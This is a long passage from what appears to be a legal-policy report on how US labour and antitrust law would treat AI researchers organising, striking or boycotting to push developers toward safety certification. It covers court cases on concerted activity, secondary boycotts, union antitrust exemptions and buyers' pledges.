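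A group counts as a "labour organisation" if employees take part in it and one of its purposes is to deal with employers about grievances, pay or working conditions. It doesn't need an election, dues or even a name. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that OpenAI's staff could call their group a research council if "union" sounds too adversarial, but the name would make no legal difference. A council that took complaints to management would probably be a labour organisation, and the limits on union pressure would apply to it. Those limits might not apply to a support group that advised employees but never dealt with an employer.

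The company couldn't set up a tame council of its own, because the Act forbids employers to dominate or fund a labour organisation.

### Acting together without a union

Section 7 of the Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. On a bitterly cold day in January 1959, seven machinists walked out of a Baltimore machine shop because the furnace had broken down. The company fired them for leaving without permission. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for the machinists, although they had no union and had made no specific demand before they left. The Court did not judge whether walking out had been wise.

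Alexander relies on this protection when he says that two employees behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough. Two generally would be enough if their complaint concerned their work. One employee acting alone is a harder case, and the Board's rulings on it change with its membership. OnLabor (2023) reported that the Board had widened its definition of concerted activity, undoing a narrower decision from 2019, but a later Board can narrow it again.

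In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), staff at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed writing an anti-union law into the state constitution. The Supreme Court held that the Act protected them even though these issues reached beyond their own workplace, since employees often improve their conditions through politics. It warned that at some point the link to employees' own interests becomes too weak for the Act to protect them. The staff also wanted to distribute the newsletter in non-working areas on their own time, which costs an employer far less than a strike.

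Some safety demands, such as protection for whistleblowers, have an obvious link to the job, but a general fear of catastrophe probably doesn't. A global catastrophe caused by AI would worsen working conditions at OpenAI too, but Alexander expects the law not to cover a danger that harms the workplace no more than everything else. The Act has a special rule for people who stop work because of "abnormally dangerous conditions", but it applies to dangers at the place of employment.

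Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. In 1949, television technicians in a contract dispute with their station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. In *NLRB v. Local 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court let the station fire them for disloyalty. Researchers who publicly call their employer's model dangerous should therefore explain how the complaint relates to their own work. Even then, they can't publish trade secrets.

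The Act also protects a full walkout better than a selective refusal. Under the Board's usual rule, employees who refuse one part of their job while drawing pay for the rest are on a "partial strike", and the company may discipline or fire them. If researchers followed Alexander's plan and refused to build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor, but kept working on other projects, they would probably lose the Act's protection. *Unions for AI safety?*, an earlier forum post in favour of organising, proposes slowdowns across several companies, which have the same problem.

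### What the employer must discuss

An employer's duty to negotiate is separate from its employees' protection against firing. A union normally needs the support of a majority of employees in a suitable group before the employer must negotiate. Employees usually show this support in a secret ballot, though an employer can also recognise a union voluntarily. Both sides must then bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions, but neither has to agree to anything.

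Bargaining over other subjects is optional. In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), a manufacturer refused to sign any contract unless the union accepted a clause requiring employees to vote on the company's last offer before a strike. The Supreme Court held that the company could propose this clause but couldn't refuse to sign a contract without it, because it concerned the union's dealings with its own members. The rule also applies to unions, so a majority union that struck to force a limit on model design could be breaking its own duty to bargain.

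Model design is almost certainly an optional subject of bargaining. *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) concerned a cleaning and maintenance contractor that gave up an unprofitable contract with a Brooklyn nursing home and dismissed the 35 employees who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. It listed "product type and design" among the choices that affect employment too indirectly to require bargaining. For choices that directly eliminate jobs, it required bargaining only if the benefit to labour relations outweighed the burden on the business.

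An employer would therefore have to bargain over only some parts of a certification standard. It would probably have to bargain over protection for staff who report faults to the certifier, and perhaps over how many people share the testing work. It could decline to bargain over how many simulated networks a model may break into before the company must withhold it.

The staff would have their best case on the automation of AI research. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor to save on labour costs. Researchers could argue that an AI agent doing their old work for less money is much like that contractor. Their employer would answer that it was changing its line of business, or building something its researchers couldn't have built. The Board has yet to decide a case on layoffs caused by AI.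 If the researchers won, they would gain a say over their jobs, but they couldn't use it to insist on a safety threshold.

Alexander expects AI staff to stay informal partly for this reason. A recognised union can make the company bargain, but it faces closer scrutiny if it pursues causes unrelated to work. An informal group that represents no majority has no duty to bargain, so a strike over model design can't breach one, but the group also can't make the company respond to it.

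### Losing the job without being fired

An employer may not fire people for a protected strike, but it may hire permanent replacements. The Supreme Court accepted this in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938). Replaced strikers who offer to return go on a list for future vacancies, so they may not be rehired if nobody leaves. But if an unfair labour practice by the employer, such as firing an organiser, causes or prolongs the strike, the strikers can have their jobs back even if the employer has to dismiss the replacements.

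In September 2026 about 14,000 security guards voted to authorise a strike over unfair labour practices. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) lists the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the places they guard. The legal reason for a strike matters much more to guards than to researchers, because guards are far easier to replace.

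Strikers also have to avoid damaging the employer's property. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), drivers walked out after their trucks had been loaded with wet concrete, and the Supreme Court let the company's lawsuit proceed because, by the company's account, the union hadn't taken reasonable precautions against the damage. Researchers who left a large training run to corrupt itself overnight would risk a similar lawsuit, so they would be wiser to save the run and hand it over before leaving.

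Alexander responds to most of these dangers by arguing that researchers are too scarce for AI companies to use these rights against them, and that firing people for raising safety concerns would be a public relations disaster. He thinks employees could even strike over something unrelated to their work, since they would lose only their legal protection against being fired.

That is persuasive for a large group of leading researchers at their own company, but it doesn't help lower-level workers who also see evidence of danger. The Nation (2025) described an organiser among about 1,400 raters who evaluated Google's AI for a contractor, GlobalLogic, which fired him in February 2025 amid conflicts over the union campaign. He and others complained to the Board, but the Trump administration had left it unable to function properly. The Board has since regained enough members to decide cases but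 has a heavy backlog. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, the labour law professor Kate Andrias says that even when the Board works, penalties for illegal firings are close to nonexistent.

### Pressure on somebody else's employer

Scarcity helps employees even less when they want to put pressure on companies other than their own. Section 8(b)(4)(B) of the Act forbids a labour organisation to call a strike, or to threaten or coerce a business, if one of its aims is to force one person or business to stop dealing with another. Congress wanted unions to fight their own employers without involving companies that had no part in the dispute.

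The best test of this rule for a safety campaign came from a protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On 9 January 1980, the president of the International Longshoremen's Association told dockworkers from Maine to Texas to stop handling Soviet cargo. Allied International, an American company, imported Russian wood on ships run by another American company, and a Boston firm employed the dockworkers who unloaded it. None of the three companies had a dispute with the union. One ship had to leave all its wood in Boston instead of calling at other ports. A later one sailed with a third of its planned load and unloaded in Montreal, and Allied sued the union.

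In *International Longshoremen's Association, AFL-CIO, et al. v. Allied International, Inc.* (1982), the union argued that it only wanted to spare its members from work they found morally repugnant. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a union is responsible for the foreseeable consequences of its boycott, and noted that many illegal boycotts spare people distasteful work. The justices refused to make an exception for political motives because the statute contains none and judges would struggle to separate political aims from labour aims. They also rejected the union's free-speech defence because it had other ways to protest that didn't coerce anyone.

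AI staff who refused on grounds of conscience to serve an uncertified developer would be making almost the same argument as the dockworkers. Their cause might be better, but the Court ruled against the dockworkers despite calling their aims understandable and even commendable.

Unions may still try to persuade customers and managers. In *DeBartolo v. Florida Gulf Coast Building Trades Council* (1988), a union in a dispute with a builder at a Tampa shopping mall handed out leaflets asking customers not to shop at any of the mall's stores. The Supreme Court held that peaceful leafleting without picketing wasn't coercion, partly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment. In *NLRB v. Servette* (1964), the Court allowed a union to ask supermarket managers to stop stocking a distributor's goods, since deciding what to stock was the managers' job. A union of AI researchers could therefore write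 to a cloud company's executives and ask them to drop a developer, or leaflet the cloud company's customers. The union would break the law if it used the leaflets to tell the cloud company's engineers to stop work.

### Hot cargo and the farmworkers' advantage

Section 8(e), added in 1959, forbids contracts that would make such pressure permanent. In these "hot cargo" agreements, an employer promises a union not to handle another company's products or not to do business with it. If a union persuaded Microsoft to sign a promise not to rent computers to uncertified developers, the promise would be void and both sides would have committed an unfair labour practice. The agreement need not be in writing. It also need not cover a whole market, as the First Circuit noted in *American Steel Erectors, Inc. v. Local Union No. 7* (2008); pressing one neutral company to drop one non-union firm can be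 enough.

Congress made exceptions for the garment and construction industries. Clothing companies often send cut cloth to small workshops for sewing. The companies set the price, so the Act lets garment unions make agreements with them and not only with the workshops. The construction exception covers work done at the building site, where employees of many contractors work side by side.

AI has a similar chain. Andrias notes that engineers, cloud staff, data annotators and content moderators at many firms contribute to a model. But no exception covers these workers. Unions whose members are building a data centre could bargain with their contractor over who else works on the site, but the construction exception wouldn't let them decide whose models run there after it opens.

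A union can also protect its own members' work, even if another company loses business as a result. In *National Woodwork Manufacturers v. NLRB* (1967), the Supreme Court allowed carpenters to insist that their employer not bring in ready-made doors, because they wanted to keep the work of cutting and fitting them. Researchers could rely on this ruling to keep some of their own tasks from being given to an outside supplier's AI agents. They couldn't rely on it to reject the supplier simply for lacking a safety certificate, because that demand would serve an aim outside their own employment.

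The Coalition of Immokalee Workers could do what these rules forbid because the 1935 Act excludes agricultural labourers from its definition of "employees". The Act defines a labour organisation as one in which employees take part, so an organisation consisting only of farmworkers doesn't qualify. It is therefore free to picket a supermarket until the supermarket stops buying from a grower, and to sign the Fair Food Program's contracts with buyers. If a supermarket promised an ordinary union to drop suspended growers, the promise would look very much like a hot cargo agreement.

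Because of the exclusion, federal law didn't stop growers from firing farmworkers who organised, or require growers to bargain with them. AI researchers are in the opposite position, with protection at their own company but little freedom to act outside it. An organisation made up entirely of supervisors and managers might avoid the secondary boycott rules as the farmworkers did, but its members would then be as easy to fire.

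### How unions keep their antitrust exemption

Courts at first used the Sherman Act against strikes, until Congress declared in 1914 that human labour "is not a commodity" and in 1932 stopped federal judges from issuing most injunctions in labour disputes. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court read these laws as creating an antitrust exemption for unions. The brewer Anheuser-Busch had given machinists a job that carpenters claimed, so the carpenters struck and asked people not to buy the beer. Prosecutors charged their leaders under the Sherman Act. The Court threw out the case and held that antitrust law doesn't apply to a union as long as it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with non-labour groups.

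Employers almost always count as a non-labour group. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union in New York City got contractors to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members, and got those manufacturers to sell only to contractors that also employed its members. The employers joined in, shut out competitors from elsewhere and raised prices. The union wanted jobs and better wages for its members, but the Court held that it couldn't help businesses set up a monopoly.

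But if unions lost their exemption whenever they made a deal with an employer, no union could safely sign a wage agreement. Courts therefore added another exemption for bargaining. It generally protects terms that result from genuine bargaining, deal with wages, hours or working conditions, and mainly affect the parties to the agreement.

The Supreme Court limited unions' exemption from antitrust law in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company claimed that the miners' union had agreed with large operators to demand the same high wages from small ones, whether or not they could pay, to drive them out of business. The Court held that a union may decide on its own to seek the same wage everywhere, but loses the exemption if it promises one group of employers to impose that wage on others. In *Connell Construction v. Plumbers Local 100* (1975), a Dallas union picketed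 a general contractor until the contractor agreed to hire only plumbing firms that had signed with the union. The union didn't represent the contractor's employees or want to. The Court refused the exemption because the agreement kept non-union firms out of the market however efficient they were. It also held that the construction exception to section 8(e) didn't cover a deal with a contractor whose staff the union wasn't trying to represent.

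A scheme can fall outside the *Hutcheson* exemption even if a union devised it alone. An ironworkers' union in Boston took 85 cents an hour from its members' pay and used the money to help unionised contractors underbid others. The First Circuit held that the *Hutcheson* exemption did not apply because the deduction was part of a contract with employers and the union paid the subsidies under agreements with the winning contractors. It sent the case back to examine more closely whether the bargaining exemption applied.

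But a union that falls outside the exemption can still defeat an antitrust claim. When Allied International sued the dockworkers, it also asked for triple damages under the Sherman Act. In *Allied International, Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1981), the First Circuit agreed that a protest against Soviet policy served no legitimate union interest and so fell outside the exemption. It rejected the antitrust claim anyway, because the union had acted alone and stood to gain nothing commercially. The judges thought a mere refusal to work would rarely violate the Sherman Act in those circumstances.

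### Can unions agree on what their employers can't?

Alexander claims that negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, so staff at two laboratories could agree on limits that their executives can't. OpenAI's organisers would ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic built the hard-to-monitor model. Each company could then refrain from building it without fearing that the other would go ahead.

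An agreement between two groups of employees meets the first condition for the exemption because it involves no non-labour group. Whether it serves a legitimate union interest depends on the demand. A demand about the automation of research jobs would qualify more easily than one about monitoring a model's reasoning. Even if a court refused the exemption, the researchers could cite the dockworkers' case and argue that they had merely declined to work.

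Antitrust problems arise when the companies respond. If OpenAI signed a contract with its staff not to build the model, that contract would be a combination with a non-labour group, so OpenAI and the union would need the bargaining exemption. A promise not to develop a product restricts the market for AI and has at best an indirect connection to wages and hours. If OpenAI signed only on condition that Anthropic's staff extracted the same promise, the deal would look much like *Pennington*, because one employer would be using a union to control its competitor. A court might also treat the two contracts as a single agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic.

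Alexander concedes that his example may be on the border of legality, and that much would depend on whether it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives. A plaintiff could already cite an Irish Times report that Altman told an employee meeting in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. If staff arranged matching refusals a month later, a lawyer would ask whether Altman had encouraged them. The scheme is therefore safest when management really opposes it, which rules out one of Alexander's main uses for it, giving well-meaning executives options that antitrust law denies them.

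He isn't much troubled by the risk. He argues that litigation might outlast the time left before artificial general intelligence, that the publicity would be purely positive, and that any penalty would probably be weak. The dockworkers' case supports his point that litigation is slow. The Supreme Court ruled 27 months after the boycott began, and an early request by the Board's regional director for an injunction had failed. But a company's lawyers have to worry about triple damages however slow the court is, and they would advise against signing. The publicity could also become negative if the company told reporters that its best-paid staff had fixed the market with a competitor's staff.

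### A strike for certification

If 60 researchers stop work until their laboratory applies for a safety certificate, the stoppage is primary pressure and does not force any outside company to take sides.

The employees would have the best protection if they asked for the parts of the standard that affect their jobs, such as a safe way to report faults and enough people to run the tests. If they demanded the certificate only because the model might harm the public, the company could argue that the strike had nothing to do with working conditions and fire them. If they gave both reasons, the National Labor Relations Board would have to decide, perhaps years later, whether the demand was closely enough connected to working conditions. Either way, the company could refuse to bargain if the 60 were a minority, and could hire permanent replacements if it could find them.

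Employees and unions should also be careful with demands about auditors. Asking the company to hire an independent evaluator is safer than asking it to drop a named one. If Anthropic staff struck to end the company's contract with Accenture because of the two firms' commercial ties, Accenture could claim that the staff were forcing Anthropic to stop doing business with it. The staff would answer that the choice of auditor affected their own work, but that would be hard to show. A union contract that included a standard banning purchases from uncertified suppliers would raise the same problem, because the clause would resemble a hot cargo agreement.

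### Matching strikes at two laboratories

Suppose the staff of two laboratories strike on the same day, and each group promises to stay out until both companies apply for certification. Each group is still pressing its own employer, and neither wants its employer to stop dealing with anyone, so the ban on secondary boycotts probably doesn't cover them. However, a group that stayed out after its own company had agreed to apply would have a weaker claim to legal protection.

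Antitrust law would be a small risk for the strikers and a larger one for the companies. Each company should decide on its own whether to apply for certification, and its agreement with staff should not involve the other companies. If executives from different companies discussed when to concede, they could not use the strike as a defence.

The companies could bargain jointly with recognised unions, as employers in some industries do. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme Court let American football teams jointly impose a fixed salary of $1,000 a week on practice players after talks with the players' union broke down, because the salary was a subject of bargaining. A joint deal between two AI companies and their unions could probably set rules for whistleblowers or staffing safety teams in the same way, but a joint pause in training would be much harder to defend.

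### A strike to cut off another developer

In the last case, engineers at a cloud company strike until it stops renting computers to an uncertified developer. Because a labour organisation called the strike to make one business stop dealing with another, there is little room to argue that it is lawful. Neither the engineers' concern for safety nor their wish to avoid contributing to the developer's work is a defence.

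The cloud company may fire the strikers, because the Act doesn't protect an illegal secondary strike. The Board must give such cases priority and ask a court for an injunction if it has reasonable cause to believe the charge is true. Strikers who ignored the injunction could be held in contempt. The cloud company and the developer may sue the union for their actual losses under section 303 of the Labor Management Relations Act.

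Those losses could be large. Take the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in annual revenue. If the strike costs it a tenth of its sales for two weeks, and its margin on them is 50%, it loses

$40 billion × 0.10 × 2/52 × 0.50 ≈ $77 million

A union with 1,000 members who each pay $500 a year in dues collects $500,000 a year. The developer can take only the union's assets, not its members' personal property, so a group with no money has less to lose. This is the best argument for Alexander's view that penalties would be weak, but an established union that lent its name or its strike fund would have a great deal to lose.

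The engineers could lawfully hand out leaflets to the public and ask their executives to drop the developer. If no labour organisation backed a walkout, section 8(b)(4) wouldn't apply to it, but a group that organised a walkout and presented demands to management would soon look like a labour organisation.

### Doubts that a union can form

Some people sympathetic to AI safety doubt that researchers will ever organise in large numbers. Researchers who strike could lose unvested shares or visas, many of the most influential are supervisors, and employers have no duty to bargain over the decisions researchers care about most. Unions also have more experience protecting their own members than protecting other people, and a union elected by all of a laboratory's staff might not want to slow development.

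Only about 6% of US private-sector employees belong to a union, and in professional and technical services the share is 1.3%, according to Andrias. Employers can delay recognition for months or years with legal challenges. A union that won recognition could bargain only with its members' employer.

Despite these figures, Andrias sees some reason for hope. She points out that Hollywood's writers and actors used strikes and bargaining to win rules on how studios may use AI. She also cites research suggesting that professional pride can unite tech workers when an employer acts against what they believe technology is for.

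There are signs that employees' attitudes are changing. Bansal quotes an organiser at Meta's London office who says that colleagues used to accept the risk of layoffs in exchange for high pay, until the company began recording their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. In May 2026 staff posted flyers against the programme in at least five of Meta's US offices. Workplace monitoring is much more clearly a working condition than the danger of a future model is, so it is easier to organise around and safer to protest against.

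Most of the doubts concern a recognised union with majority support. A few dozen researchers could walk out together, as the seven machinists did in Baltimore, without an election, a contract or the agreement of colleagues who want to develop AI faster. To have leverage, they would have to be people the company couldn't replace before its next model was due.

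## US law on consumer boycotts and political campaigns

In April 1982 the Supreme Court rejected the free-speech defence of dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo. Less than three months later, it held that the First Amendment protected a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi. Both groups had hurt private businesses to protest against a government's actions. But Congress had restricted boycotts by unions, including the dockworkers' union, while the Mississippi boycotters were ordinary customers.

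### The shops of Port Gibson

In March 1966, black residents of Claiborne County gave white officials a list of demands for racial equality. When the officials did not meet the demands, several hundred people at a meeting of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, voted to boycott the area's white merchants. Supporters picketed and gave speeches. Some stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of black customers, which organisers read aloud in church and published in a local newspaper. A few people fired shots at houses and threw a brick through a windscreen.

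Seventeen merchants sued, and in 1976 a state judge held 130 defendants each liable for the full $1.25 million in damages. He gave three grounds: malicious interference with the merchants' businesses, a state ban on secondary boycotts, and state antitrust law, because the boycott had moved trade from white merchants to black ones. Mississippi's highest court upheld liability only for interference, based on the violence and threats.

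In *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment. It held that the peaceful parts of the boycott were constitutionally protected, and that speech keeps its protection even if it embarrasses people or pressures them into acting. The merchants could recover only the losses caused by violence or threats of violence. They also couldn't collect damages from people merely for attending NAACP meetings or watching the shops.

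An AI developer would point to the limits of this ruling. The Court described a political boycott meant to secure "rights guaranteed by the Constitution itself", and there is no constitutional right to certified AI. The Court also repeated that the law may prohibit businesses from joining together to suppress competition.

The first limit may not matter much in an antitrust case. In *Missouri v. National Organization for Women* (1980), a women's group had urged other organisations not to hold conventions in states that hadn't ratified the proposed Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri's hotels lost business, but a federal appeals court held that the Sherman Act didn't cover this kind of political campaign.

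### Lawyers who wanted higher fees

The lawyers in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, a 1990 U.S. Supreme Court case, also claimed a public purpose. They were private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly accepted court appointments to defend poor people. In 1983 they agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, which were $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court. They argued that better pay would give poor defendants better lawyers. The criminal courts could hardly function without them, so the city gave in and raised the rate to $35.

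The FTC then brought a case against the lawyers. An appeals court called their boycott a "classic restraint of trade" but thought its political message might deserve some protection. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim that the First Amendment made the boycott immune, and declined to judge whether the higher fees were good for society. It also applied the per se rule, by six votes to three, without requiring proof that the lawyers had market power. Justice Brennan, dissenting in part, agreed that political boycotts are not automatically immune but objected to condemning this one under a per se rule.

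| | Claiborne Hardware | Trial Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Who refused | Shoppers | Sellers of legal services |
| Whether they competed with one another | No | Yes |
| What they stood to gain | Equal treatment | Higher fees |
| Who received the demand | Local officials and merchants | The city government, which also paid the fees |

The lawyers lost because they were competitors who had agreed on a price and would receive the increase themselves. Wanting something from a government can't explain the loss, because the group that won wanted that too.

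Companies that pledge to buy only certified AI are customers, like the shoppers, but many of them compete with one another, and a bank that insists on a safer model is partly protecting its own profits. A court would probably therefore treat their pledge as a commercial agreement.

### Asking the government for a rule

Competitors have much more freedom when they ask a government to act. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The campaign was also meant to turn the public and the truckers' customers against the truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't forbid the campaign, even though the railroads wanted to destroy a competitor and the truckers suffered some direct harm.

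This protection, known as petitioning immunity, would let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly ask Congress to require a certificate for every frontier model. It also covers the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption. It doesn't cover a sham, such as a series of baseless objections filed only to delay a competitor.

Antitrust immunity for petitioning the government also doesn't cover a boycott used to win a law. The Washington lawyers could have lobbied the city together for higher fees, but they couldn't jointly stop work until the city agreed. A boycott differs from a petition because private companies restrict the market themselves before the government has decided whether to. Cloud companies could therefore campaign together for a certification law, but if they agreed to cut off uncertified developers until Congress passed it, the immunity wouldn't protect that agreement.

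### Advertisers and brand safety

A dispute over online advertising is the best recent guide to how courts might treat a buyers' pledge. In 2019, members of the World Federation of Advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to help brands keep their advertisements away from harmful content. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, many advertisers left the platform. X sued the federation and several brands in August 2024, alleging an illegal boycott.

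Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case on 26 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). A private plaintiff must show antitrust injury, harm of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent, and she found none. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary hostile to X, quotes her reasoning. X hadn't alleged that any competing platform was behind the boycott. Boyle wrote that if GARM stood between X and the advertisers, that was equivalent to "the advertiser-customers themselves deciding not to deal". X's exhibits included an email in which GARM's head told an advertiser that such decisions were up to each member.

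This reasoning would help banks that jointly avoided an uncertified developer, provided no rival developer had organised them. But X has appealed, and the Justice Department supports it (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, argues that Boyle confused whether X had suffered the right kind of injury with whether the boycott had harmed competition. In its view, a seller that loses revenue to a boycott by powerful buyers has suffered the right kind of injury. On 4 November, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the brands had asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

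*The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (Webster, 2024) reports that GARM closed within days of the lawsuit, before the ruling, because it couldn't afford to fight. The federation settled with X in July 2026, four months after winning in the lower court, and promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). A similar lawsuit could bankrupt a certifier that also ran a buyers' pledge. That would be less likely if a separate organisation ran the pledge.

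### The FTC's orders against advertising agencies

The FTC doesn't have to show antitrust injury, so it could challenge a pledge even if private plaintiffs like X could not. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its competitor Interpublic for $13.5 billion, the FTC reviewed the merger and imposed conditions. The final order, approved in September 2025, forbids Omnicom to withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views, unless an individual customer expressly tells it to (FTC 2025). A monitor checks compliance.

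In 2026 the FTC and eight states brought a similar case against three other large agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. They alleged that the agencies had colluded from 2018 on a common "brand safety floor", under which websites carrying "misinformation" risked losing all advertising. The FTC argued that agencies would normally compete to offer clients the best or cheapest protection, and that the common floor reduced this competition. The agencies settled, and a federal court in Texas approved the orders. The case shows what the FTC is willing to challenge, but the settlement leaves open whether the FTC would have won at trial.

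Consulting firms that choose AI models for their clients would be in a similar position if they agreed to reject every uncertified model. They could reduce the risk by following the exception in the Omnicom order, under which each client would decide whether it wanted only certified models and put that decision in its own written instructions.

The wording of the certification standard also affects the risk of FTC action. The FTC's cases concerned political viewpoints, so a standard that marked models down for "misinformation" would be more likely to attract its attention than a test of whether a model can break into computer networks. A politically neutral standard would still carry some risk, because the FTC also objected to competitors agreeing on any common minimum standard.

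### Asset managers and coal

Texas and other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, the three largest US asset managers, in November 2024. The states alleged that the three had used their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less coal, and that this had raised electricity prices. The states cited the asset managers' membership in climate coalitions as part of their evidence of an agreement.

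Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed in August 2025, finding enough circumstantial evidence to suggest a joint effort to reduce output (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). BlackRock calls the theory "absurd", and State Street also denies collusion. Vanguard settled before trial in February 2026. It paid $29.5 million, dropped its climate commitments and promised not to use divestment, or the threat of it, to change how companies behave, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026).

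The other two defendants, BlackRock and State Street, have since had the case narrowed. But Iowa and Nebraska may still pursue claims on behalf of residents who buy electricity, Jarvis reported in November (*BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, 2026).

The coal case is a more serious warning for investors than for buyers. A bank that avoids an uncertified model is deciding what to buy. But if three funds with shares in several AI developers jointly pressed all of them to pause training, the campaign could reduce the whole industry's output, much as the states say happened with coal. The funds would have a better defence if each separately asked the companies it invested in to obtain a certificate and left them to decide how many models to build.

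### False statements and broken contracts

Whether a campaign is liable for defamation depends on what it says about the developer. "This developer has no safety certificate" is not defamatory if it is true. "This developer failed its safety audit" is a false statement of fact if the developer never applied for an audit. "This model is unsafe" may be an opinion, but a court could read it as implying that the speaker knows of a failed test.

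A developer famous enough to count as a public figure, if suing over a false statement, would have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this test to a magazine's loudspeaker review that had wrongly described how the sound of instruments seemed to move around the room. The manufacturer lost because the evidence didn't show that the magazine had published the error knowingly or recklessly. A little-known start-up may need to prove only that the speaker was careless.

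An accurate statement about a developer's status can become false within days if the developer passes a new test, so campaigners should date every such statement and check the certifier's register before repeating it.

Critics of a company can also face lawsuits and government investigations. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had criticised it, over the group's data collection. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X had sued to punish the group for what it had published (Fortune, 2024). The FTC and two state attorneys general also investigated Media Matters, another critic of X. The Cato Institute reports that courts blocked both state investigations, partly because they appeared retaliatory. It adds that a district court ruled against the FTC, which appealed.

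A separate claim, interference with contract, arises when someone who knows about a contract improperly persuades one party to break it. The rules vary by state, but a customer who can leave at any time breaks no contract by leaving. A campaign could be liable, however, if it urged customers on binding multi-year contracts to stop paying. Asking these customers not to renew would be safer.

*Claiborne Hardware* began with an interference claim, so peaceful political campaigners have a constitutional defence to such claims in some cases. Businesses pursuing their own commercial interests would find that defence harder to use.

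### The same call from three groups

Suppose a developer has no certificate and three groups each publish the same sentence: "Do not buy or use this model until its developer holds a safety certificate."

The first is a group of 20,000 private users who cancel their subscriptions. They don't compete with the developer or with one another, and they make no money from the campaign. Their position is close to that of the shoppers in Port Gibson, and would be closer if they also asked Congress for a certification law. The developer would have little chance of winning an antitrust case against them. But if each subscription costs $20 a month, the developer loses $4.8 million a year, which is about 0.012% of the hypothetical developer's $40 billion revenue and might be too little for its managers to notice.

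The second caller is a trade association of 50 banks. If it publishes the sentence as advice that each bank is free to ignore, it has a good defence. GARM made the same argument about its members, and courts have accepted it from professional bodies that only gave advice. If the banks promise one another to follow the advice, they lose that defence. The ruling against X would help them if it survives appeal, but it wouldn't stop the FTC.

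The third group that might call on customers to leave is rival developers, who stand to win those customers. Jointly publishing a truthful statement isn't in itself a boycott, but a plaintiff would use it as evidence that the developers had agreed to do more. If they also refused to serve companies that still used the uncertified model, they would be doing what the dress manufacturers did when they cut off shops that sold copies, and a court might apply the per se rule. They also need to be more careful about their facts than users do, because under the Lanham Act a company can sue a competitor for false or misleading advertising without proving that the competitor knew it was false.

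The rivals would have much stronger protection if they asked Congress to ban uncertified models. Petitioning immunity would then cover them even if they wanted the ban mainly to get rid of a competitor.

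## Government clearance and government-backed certification

Companies planning a joint refusal to deal can find out whether the government objects without waiting for a lawsuit. They can ask the Justice Department for its view, notify it of their standards work, join a government-sponsored agreement, or persuade Congress to change the law. The strongest protections are the hardest to get. The government can also attach a consequence to the certificate itself, so that nobody has to organise a boycott.

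| Route | What participants get | Who can still win against them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department intends to sue | Private plaintiffs, states, the FTC and, if it changes its mind, the department | Often months |
| Notification of joint research or standards work | The rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages | Anyone who proves harm to competition | Notice is due within 90 days of the start |
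| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Any plaintiff, unless the participants prove that they kept to the agreement; even then, a plaintiff who proves that their purpose was to violate antitrust law | About three months in the 2020 pandemic |
| Act of Congress | Whatever protection Congress writes | Depends on the text | Possibly years |

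### Asking the Justice Department

In a business review, companies describe a plan they haven't yet carried out, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In July 2020 the department reviewed Avanci, a platform for licensing 5G patents, and concluded that the platform was unlikely to harm competition. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* notes that patent owners' freedom to license their patents outside the platform was an important safeguard.

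Banks that planned a joint pledge to buy only certified AI could similarly expect the department to ask whether each bank would remain free to buy from an uncertified developer. A yes would reassure the department but give the developer a reason to doubt the banks' threat not to buy from it.

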